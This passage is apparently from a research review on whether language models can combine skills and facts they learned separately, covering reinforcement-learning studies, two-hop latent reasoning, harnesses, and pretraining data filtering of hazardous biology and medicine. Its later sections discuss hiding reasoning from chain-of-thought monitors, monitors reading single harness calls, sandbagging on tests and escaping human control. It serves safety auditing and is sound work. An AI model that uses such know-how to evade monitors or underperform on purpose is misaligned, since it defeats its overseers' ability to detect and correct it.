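The number of parts is probably the most important difference. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance of at least one success in G attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ. This is 81% for 16 attempts with p at 10%, but less than 1% for 8 attempts with p at 0.1%. The training method in both studies compares attempts at the same question, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails.

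Yuan's model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. Krishnamurthy's model had to start with problems of at least three parts. The two-part examples may have helped mainly by making the first successes possible.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, put this into a formula. Let p be the probability that a model takes some useful step, such as passing the output of one function to the next, and let Δ be how much more often it succeeds when it takes that step. The push that reinforcement learning gives to the step is proportional to

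p(1 − p)Δ

The push is 250 times as strong at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.001, and it is zero at p = 0. Kong and colleagues tested these ideas on a version of Yuan's string task. Their starting model had learned from worked examples with three steps and solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single steps raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-step problems instead raised it to 42.6%.

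The best evidence that the starting success rate matters comes from Shin and colleagues, who also used Yuan's functions. They trained a small transformer on chains of one and two functions, then applied reinforcement learning to chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, so it never received a reward, even with twice the budget. They then briefly trained it on five-function answers assembled from its own answers to single steps. Only 77% of these were correct, but reinforcement learning then raised accuracy steadily.

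So having seen some composition is not enough by itself. Shin's transformer had learned chains of two functions but still failed on chains of five, while Krishnamurthy's model learned to combine two parts and could then combine three to five. Composed examples are not always necessary either. When Shin and colleagues asked a larger model to write Python programs that combined three functions, reinforcement learning reached 54.3% without any preparation. With preparation, it reached a similar 55.6% using half as much computation.

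The smaller size of Krishnamurthy's model does not seem to be a sufficient explanation. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles to obtain new combinations from a model of the same size. They removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or one of its four-number extensions, but the model still learned to use these forms. Before the training, it could already write such expressions but rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

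Park, Kaur and Arora also found that the shape of a combination affects its difficulty. With four numbers, the smallest model answered correctly 88% of the time when it divided one pair by another, as in (A + B)/(C − D), but only 61% when it divided a single number by an expression with three, as in A/(B − C/D). In the second case, the model has to commit to the division before it has written the three-number expression. Counting the parts of a dangerous task is therefore not enough to estimate how hard it would be for a model.

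Rerunning Krishnamurthy's experiment, starting with two-part problems but without composed examples, would test the explanation directly. If the model improved, the apparent conflict would mostly disappear. If it did not, the difference might come from the tasks or from what each model learned in its original training.

### What the original training supplies

Yuan's model had no examples of combined string functions, but its training data included a lot of computer code, where one function often uses the output of another. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out that this makes it hard to tell whether reinforcement learning created the ability to combine functions or strengthened an ability the model already had. To avoid this problem, they trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything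 in its training data.

The language has rules for replacing groups of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model learned to apply one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter, but with a limit on answer length that left too little room to write out every step of the hardest problems. The original model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps into valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

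The model did not need to have seen these shortcuts to develop them, but it developed them reliably only if its original training contained chains of consecutive replacements. When the researchers made chains less common but kept the total number of replacements about the same, the model largely failed to develop the shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step, so they could also see why rejection fine-tuning stopped improving. A response with a correct final answer may contain an invalid step that didn't affect the result. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole response, including that step. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same question, so it discourages steps that are common in the failures. This plausibly explains why Yuan's model learned so much more from the same problems through reinforcement learning than through next-token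 training.

The pattern also held for Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly used one kind of shortcut on seven of nine circuits, although it had neither seen that shortcut demonstrated nor needed it in training. An auditor needs to know what the model can do after training that it could not practically do before, and it matters little whether that is called a new skill or a rearrangement of old ones.

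### Consequences for an audit

These results complicate the second step of the compositional argument, which is that models can combine parts that never appeared together in their training. A model that can perform every step of a dangerous task may still fail at the whole task because it hasn't learned to combine the steps.

That failure may not last. If practice in combining some skills helps with others, a developer could remove every example of a dangerous combination and still teach the model to make it by training on ordinary tasks. The transfer to Countdown is a small example. Shin and colleagues provide another, using short computer programs built from commands such as sorting lines or keeping the first five. Their model learned 119 commands individually but never saw 30 of them combined with any other command. After practising combinations of the remaining commands, it got 88% of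 programs right when they used only those commands. Accuracy was 73% when a program included one of the 30, and 46% when all its commands came from the 30. Leaving commands out of the combined practice made the model worse at combining them, but it could still do so some of the time.

Every skill in these experiments is harmless. Most involve tasks with answers that a computer can check, which makes reinforcement learning easier. A computer can also check success at some parts of computer intrusion, but comparing strings cannot show whether a laboratory procedure works. Practical laboratory skills may also be harder to break into distinct steps. The experiments show how a model could learn to combine dangerous skills, but they do not test whether any model can.

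### Composition supplied by software

Some of the combining can happen outside the model. Developers often run a model inside a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, stores intermediate results and selects what the model sees at each call. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long document outside the model's prompt. The model writes a program that divides the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model, and combines the answers.

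Suppose someone wants to count the complaints in a million customer messages. A model that reads them all at once may miscount. The harness can instead give the model a few messages per call and use an ordinary program to add up the results. Each call then resembles tasks from the model's training, even though the complete task may be much larger than any of them.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab used reinforcement learning to train a model on short tasks, with and without harnesses, and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. In one case, the training documents had at most 64,000 tokens and the test documents had 2 to 4 million. Inside the recursive harness, the model often did nearly as well on the long tasks as on the short ones. Without a harness, it improved less on the long tasks, even though it often did better on the short ones. Training inside the recursive harness also carried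 over to other subjects that called for a similar method, for example from comparing writing styles to comparing mathematics problems.

The researchers then trained the model on individual calls, using artificial exercises that imitated what it would see inside the harness. The resulting system, RLM-27B, scored 26.9% higher on average across a set of difficult tasks than the untrained model in the same harness, and used about half as many tokens.

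The harness works best when a task divides into pieces that the model can already handle, and it cannot supply a skill that is missing from every call. But it can make up for a model's weakness at combining skills, so testing the model alone may underestimate what a user with suitable software could do. A monitor that reads only one call also cannot detect what the program will do with the answer.

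## Experiments on combining facts

A model may have learned that Ann's closest friend is Joe and that Joe was born in 1987, and still be unable to say when Ann's closest friend was born. Facts are in one respect easier to study than skills, because researchers can invent facts about fictional people and so know that the original training data contained neither the facts nor their combination. The results depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning before it answers.

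### Two-hop questions and their shortcuts

In the usual design, researchers ask a model for each fact separately and then ask the two-hop question without naming the bridge entity, the link between the two facts (here, Joe). They usually ask the two-hop question twice, once allowing a chain of thought and once demanding an immediate answer.

A model that immediately gives a correct answer may have taken a shortcut instead of combining facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which hosted them in 1984. But Johansson is American, so many texts mention her and the United States together, and a model could answer correctly without retrieving the year. It could also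 guess the United States because that is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training, along with cases that a model could guess. Models could still answer some of the remaining questions, but only certain types.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the order in which the entities in a chain of facts become readable across the layers of GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. If a model worked through a four-hop question one fact at a time, the first bridge entity (the answer to the first step) should appear in an earlier layer than the final answer. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer first became readable around layer 4 on average, and the first bridge entity between layers 5 and 6. Liu and colleagues did not see this reversal on two-hop questions. They think that the wording of a question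 can activate knowledge about the answer directly, and that deeper layers then select from whatever the early layers have recalled. Even when Llama 3 8B could answer every single-fact question in a chain, it got 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop questions right.

### Invented people

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out shortcuts by giving models further training on facts about fictional characters. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 such chains they created, the training included both facts and the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to join facts. For the other 243, the training included only the separate facts, and the two-hop questions were the test. Each question appeared in 30 different wordings so that the models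 would learn the fact and not just a sentence.

All four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) learned the separate facts. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the spouse's name first, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing it. Even the probabilities that the two open models assigned then were no higher for the right city than for a city from a question about someone else.

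The order of the layers does not seem to explain this. A model has to find Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, so the marriage has to be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by teaching Llama 3 the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, but this did not help. An extra training signal that pushed the model to represent the spouse partway through its computation did not help either. The model learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

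The result changed when only one of the two facts was invented. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned about Scala in its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any intermediate steps. No shortcut could explain this, because the person was invented for the experiment.

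That score is still low. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it should have answered roughly 64% of the two-hop questions if it could always combine the facts it recalled. It answered less than a third as many.

The models also had some success when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. The same-document result is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on text that mentions Russ and Showing together can learn to associate them directly. When both facts are in the prompt, the model only has to combine them.

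### Larger models and familiar facts

By January 2026, large commercial models could join familiar facts much more often. One typical question asked for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla's age and radon together, and always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%. With no written reasoning, the models scored as follows:

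| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better. There is a small chance that the figures for Gemini 3 Pro are too high, because Google offers no way to switch off the model's reasoning, and some of it might have gone unreported.

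The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler in the prompt, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but a model runs its layers on every token, so they give it more computation. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. An auditor who tests a model only with questions without filler could therefore considerably underestimate its latent reasoning.

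Models were better at looking up several independent facts than at following a chain of lookups. In 128 attempts each, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 always gave the correct sum of uranium's atomic number and the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. A chain is harder because the model cannot start the next lookup until it has the result of the previous one.

Subramani tested two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 24 new questions, with at least 20 attempts at each. Several of them are versions of one question, which asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name Belgrade's airport bears. In the harder versions, a description takes the place of Belgrade, which adds a step to the chain:

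| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, yet adding it cut Astra's accuracy by two thirds. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle roughly four or five hops and Sol two or three. These estimates are informal, and Subramani picked the questions in the table because they were instructive. However, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

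Broader tests also show a large jump. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, extended Ryan Greenblatt's earlier research to 43 benchmarks. It measured a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time without a chain of thought. The time horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019 and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The paper projected that it would reach about seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes already, but this estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on many of the tests. Some of its largest improvements were on questions that require chains of lookups.

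One possible reason is Astra's design. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes experts' worry that the reported design makes a model's reasoning opaque. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka leaves open whether this is related to reasoning without a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), such reasoning improves with some architecture changes, and also when a model gets better at predicting text in pretraining. If better prediction is enough, it will also improve in models that do not loop.

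### Small models that never join the facts

Results are much less impressive in experiments that completely control the training data. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as a friend and an enemy. Some people also appeared in texts that combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The rest appeared only in the biographies.

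For people in the plain biographies, the models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only 1–2% of two-hop questions, which is chance level. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of writing the combined texts, and none helped with these people. For people who had appeared in combined texts, the best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76%, but three-hop accuracy stayed at chance. Texts that always named the friend did not help by themselves; the models needed texts that left the name out, as the test questions did. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people and not a general method of joining facts.

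This result may not hold for all models. The largest model in the study had 774 million parameters, about a tenth the size of Llama 3 8B. In the experiment on favourite programming languages, Llama 3 joined facts about people who had never appeared in any combined text. If the result did hold for all models, an auditor could be reassured that a model would be unable to silently join two hazardous facts in its training data, provided that no text combined them or anything like them.

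Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts, all of which it saw separately. It saw only some of them in two-hop combinations. They then tested every kind of new pairing:

| Had the model used the opening fact in other combinations? | Had it used the closing fact in other combinations? | Could it join them? |
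|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes, after longer training |
| yes | no | no |
| no | no | no |

Only the last fact in the chain, which in the Scala example is who created Scala, had to be familiar from other combinations. The original training data probably included many texts that describe Scala indirectly and then discuss its creator, so the model had some practice using that fact at the end of a chain. It had no such practice with Hay's birthplace or with the birthdays of people in the plain biographies. This explanation fits all three experiments, although nobody has checked what Llama 3's training data contains about Scala.

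Zhang and colleagues also traced the failure inside their model. When the model learns a single fact, such as Hay's birthplace, its lower layers look up the city and its upper layers only convert the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers identify Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace, but the model has learned to do that only in its lower layers. Balesni and colleagues had already suggested a similar explanation, that a representation of Hay that suits the output "Hay" may not suit a lookup of facts about Hay.

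Two remedies support this diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra practice with single facts, presented as internal representations instead of words. The model then did much better on the pairings it had failed, without seeing any more two-hop examples. They also built a looped version in which the upper four layers shared their parameters with the lower four. On the second pass, this version could reuse the lookup it had learned for single facts, and it succeeded on every kind of pairing.

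This makes the reports about Astra more significant, because if looping lets a model reuse knowledge in this way, a change of architecture could remove a limitation that an auditor relied on, even with the same training data. However, an experiment with eight layers and artificial facts cannot show that this happened in Astra.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how models use facts recalled from memory and facts given in the prompt. They used real facts from Wikidata, a public database. Their questions, such as one asking for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, each required a chain of one to six facts. They removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct database link from the starting point to the answer.

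In the memory test, they counted a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about every fact in it. In the prompt test, they gave every person and place an invented name, so memory was no help, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. They ran these tests on DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off:

| Number of facts in the chain | Facts in the prompt | Facts in memory |
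|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | at least 94% | |
| 4 | 81% for Kimi | at most 12% |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

Combining facts in the prompt with the models' own knowledge helped most with long chains of facts. When the prompt contained the facts under their real names, the models answered 36–71% of the six-fact questions. A model with a search tool is often in this position, since its prompt then includes documents about things it already partly knows.

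Models can fail to combine facts even when all of them are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave three models a list of connections in a random network and asked them to name a point exactly two steps from a starting point. The models succeeded only 9–40% of the time, although they could nearly always name a direct neighbour. This task is harder than following a chain because the model must choose its own route and check that no shorter one exists.

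Smaller models can fail to combine even two facts stated in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more. Each test prompt listed the birth years of three people, followed by statements that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The other models scored close to 33%. All the models could repeat a birth year stated directly in the prompt.

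Allen-Zhu tested models that had not received the further training that commercial models get after their original training. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models had that training and are much larger, and these two factors probably explain most of the difference in results. So scale matters even when memory isn't involved, and a small model's failure is poor evidence about what a large model can do.

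The studies suggest that a large model can most easily combine facts silently when they are in its prompt. It is harder when the model has to recall familiar facts, and hardest when both facts are rare and no text has combined them with anything else. The last case is closest to what a developer would hope for with hazardous knowledge, but the most capable model tested on it in these studies was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Nobody seems to have taught two invented facts to a model as capable as Astra and asked it to combine them.

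### Inferring a fact that no document states

Two-hop questions rely on facts that the model has learned from texts stating them. But if a developer removes a dangerous fact from the training data, the model might still infer it from many indirect clues. *Connecting the Dots* tested this possibility with a harmless fact in its City 50337 experiment.

The researchers gave code names to five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements about each city, giving its distance or direction to some known city. If all you know is that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a large circle. A second distance leaves at most two points, and a third usually rules out one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single statement revealed the location, and added some random error to the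 distances.

After this training, the model named a coded city correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also use the identity it had inferred to answer questions about the city's typical food. When the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries, it put 57% of its probability on the right one. This is a two-hop question because the model must first use a new fact, the city's identity, and then a familiar one about its food.

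Without chain of thought, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities from up to 200 statements of the same kind in a prompt. This differs from two-hop questions, where models combine facts more easily when they are in the prompt. Training can accumulate small adjustments from the thousands of imprecise statements needed to infer a city's location, while a two-hop question requires only two exact statements. The comparison is not quite even, since the prompts contained far fewer statements than the training data.

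The other tasks had mixed results:

- **Coins.** The model saw individual coin flips and had to infer how biased each coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance takes at least 122 flips at a 90% confidence level. The model's answers were unreliable, but the probabilities it assigned revealed the right bias for 22 of 24 trained versions of GPT-3.5.
- **Functions.** From pairs of inputs and outputs, the model could often write the definition of a simple function, such as adding 14, but had trouble with more complex ones. When it had to compose two functions it had inferred, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.
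- **Mixtures.** When the data came from two unnamed functions at random, the model usually failed to identify both, although it did better than guessing.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. But *Connecting the Dots* judges that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer hidden facts in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences. The training data in the experiments consisted entirely of clues about the hidden facts. In ordinary training data, the clues to a removed fact would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents, though the greater variety might also help a model connect them.

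### Pointing a code name at Paris

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simple explanation for many of these results. They repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and trained a small add-on to a single layer. The add-on pushed the model's representations in nearly the same direction, whatever text the model was reading. They then discarded the add-on and trained only one fixed vector for each code name. Adding that vector to the model's representation of the name was enough to make the model answer questions about the hidden city or function.

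On this account, the model already has a concept of Paris, connected to everything it has learned about France, food and distances. Training finds a vector that makes "City 50337" act like Paris in the model's computations, because this is an efficient way to predict the distances. The model can then answer other questions about City 50337 using its existing concept of Paris, instead of one built up during training for an unknown city.

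The explanation is incomplete. Wang and colleagues found little similarity between the learned vector and the difference between the model's representations of the real name and the code name, though one would expect the two to be similar. Training again from a different random start also gave a different vector. When they trained add-ons for all layers, which is closer to ordinary practice, the model failed to infer the cities or functions at all, and they suspect it memorised the training examples instead. The ability may therefore depend on training details that developers would not normally consider relevant to safety.

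This account also limits what the experiment implies about removing dangerous facts. GPT-3.5 already had a detailed concept of Paris and lacked only the fact that a certain code name referred to it. In a comparable hazardous case, a document might hide the identity of a well-known chemical behind a label, and a model could probably work out what the label means. But if a developer had removed every mention of the chemical from the original training data, the model might have no concept to connect to the label. It would then have to construct the knowledge from general chemistry, a much harder task that these experiments did not test.

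### What weak latent reasoning protects against

Weak latent reasoning offers hardly any protection against misuse, because a person who wants dangerous information can let the model reason in writing. Balesni and colleagues' models performed at chance when they had to answer immediately, but did well on the same questions with a chain of thought. Writing a name out also solves the problem that Zhang and colleagues found in the upper layers, because the name then re-enters the model at the bottom, where the lookup works. A user can also paste the facts into the prompt or give the model a search tool. Auditors who test for hazardous knowledge without allowing written reasoning are therefore measuring an ability that few misusers would rely on.

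Written reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model neither has nor can infer, which is why developers remove material from training data. None of the two-hop experiments measures whether a model can work out which facts belong together. A two-hop question specifies the links to follow, such as from a person to their spouse and then to the spouse's birthplace. Someone who wants to assemble a dangerous procedure may not know which facts to combine, and would need the model to find the connections.

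Weak latent reasoning is more useful for overseeing the model itself. If a model must write down its intermediate steps to carry out a complicated plan, a monitor that reads the chain of thought has a chance to notice the plan. Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes' worth of silent reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex long-term planning. They note that their figures measure how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, not how much it does. Astra's estimated 15 to 40 minutes leaves a much smaller safety margin, and OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

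It is hard to judge how dangerous a model is from the number of hops it can make. Subramani guesses that a model would need at most three hops to deliberately underperform on a test in a simple way, and many more to do so undetectably or to escape human control. But trivia questions may be a poor guide even to the simple cases because, as Balesni and colleagues note, a model reasoning about its own situation often has most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and current models combine facts in the prompt far more reliably than facts from memory.

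## Experiments that remove the dangerous material

Since 2025, several teams have removed documents about a dangerous subject from a training set and trained models on the rest. If models readily rebuild missing knowledge from harmless parts, these models should still have learned much of the subject. So far, they mostly have not. However, the models were small by current standards, and most of the tests gave them little chance to reason.

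### A model that read little about dangerous biology

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted a model without "proxy" knowledge of biological threats, meaning facts that are fairly harmless themselves but often accompany dangerous expertise.

They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects, and treated any training document with at least two of the terms as suspect. The stricter of their two filters deleted every suspect document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The milder filter used a trained classifier to review the suspect documents in the final phase, and deleted 5% of the documents in that phase.

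The result was hard to measure because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of this proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the remaining multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, which had scored about 50% on the original test. The researchers found no overall loss in common sense, reading comprehension or the 53 general-exam subjects that had little to do with the filtered material.

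They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of harmful text:

| Test | Filtered models | Models with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without any help | little hazardous knowledge | little hazardous knowledge |
| After further training on unrelated text | no change | knowledge soon returned |
| After further training on the removed subject | resisted up to 10,000 steps | gave way much sooner |
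| With the missing facts in the prompt | answered well | answered poorly |

Resistance to further training matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The 10,000 steps used about 305 million tokens, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But this training takes little computation, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

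The test with facts in the prompt used 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models' success shows that they could still use the missing facts when given them, at least in this simple way. Finding an answer in a paragraph is much easier than using the paragraph to plan an experiment, and a person who has the paragraph can read it without a model.

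These results count against the idea that models readily rebuild what a filter removes, but they are not a clean test of it. The filter also removed many harmless documents that the model might have combined to rebuild the dangerous material. And most of the questions were about particular facts, which the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Even an excellent reasoner often can't deduce the result of a particular laboratory experiment from general biology.

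### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and can miss dangerous fragments in documents about something else, such as a passing mention of salmonella in an article on growing vegetables without soil. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related. A small classifier marked the medical tokens. The researchers then either didn't train the models to predict those tokens or replaced the tokens with a blank marker.

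Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data and measured how well they predicted medical text. They calculated that an unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the training computation when blank markers replaced the medical tokens, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods had a smaller effect on smaller models.

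The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and no worse on other subjects. Another model rated their free-form answers to health questions about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

This is a better test of recombination than *Deep Ignorance*, because the models kept most of their knowledge of biology. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. If medicine followed easily from biology and everyday knowledge, the larger models should have been better at working out what was missing.

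The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly, so a slowdown doesn't mean that the knowledge is absent. If the slowdown were still 7,000-fold for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1.4 × 10²² operations. By a standard estimate, each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, so a very large filtered model might know roughly as much medicine as a small unfiltered one. It may know less than that, because the slowdown grew with model size in the experiments.

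Some of the remaining knowledge may come from text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. Their classifier disagreed with their best labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. They also note that some text may improve a capability without containing any knowledge of the subject, which is the compositional argument applied to training data. A classifier that looks for medical content would not catch such text.

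Developers can also supplement filtering with training meant to weaken a model's knowledge of the removed material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model to predict medical text badly. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as one trained only on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues instead added false documents about biological threats to the training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on hazardous knowledge with these documents added.

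### Models of proteins and DNA

Some biological models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Developers often release these models openly, and several have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, reports the most controlled test. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Among the larger models, those trained without viral proteins were worse at filling in missing parts of viral protein sequences, predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, and predicting which parts of them touch. On non-viral proteins, they did about as well as the models trained on both kinds.

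The mutation results give a rough idea of how much general knowledge can make up for missing data. On viral proteins, going from the smallest to the largest model raised the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.196 for models trained with viral data and by 0.071 for models trained without it. The models without viral data therefore improved about 36% as much, though the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they improved 99% as much.

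Retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for most of the loss, while mutation predictions for some other families hardly changed. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some viral families, predictions mostly got worse for those families and not for others, so what the models learned from one family did not readily make up for missing data on another.

Anyone who had the excluded data could also reverse the filtering easily. Further training on that data restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing even with the largest model. Further training on permitted data alone recovered part of the loss in mutation prediction, but the unfiltered model stayed ahead when given the same training. The researchers caution that their tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

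Developers have also filtered larger biological models. Evo 2's training data, about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the model therefore performed worse on those viruses, and according to *Evo 2 marks first year*, it produced only random DNA when asked for them. However, Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, so the filter's effect is hard to judge.

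### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language than against scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that two groups found that filtering harmful text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful responses, even after safety training.

In *Safety Pretraining*, one of those groups, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), supplemented filtering by rewriting harmful web pages so that a model would learn about the subject in a safer context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also turned harmful passages into examples of refusals and labelled others as potentially unsafe. Together, these changes reduced the success rate of attempts to provoke harmful responses from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

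O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference is between knowledge and general tendencies. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns each from a small share of its training documents, so a filter can remove them. Being toxic or going along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge. They present this as a hypothesis, since they tested only one kind of knowledge themselves.

The compositional argument may explain the difference. A model that has never read an insult has still read all the words in it, and only has to put them together. Rathi and Radford explain their results on refusals in a similar way. They think a filtered model can learn to refuse by telling unfamiliar words from familiar ones, whereas the words in a toxic sentence are familiar from other contexts. After the same refusal training, the models that had seen blank markers in place of medical tokens refused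 medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The models that had seen the medical tokens but were not trained to predict them refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

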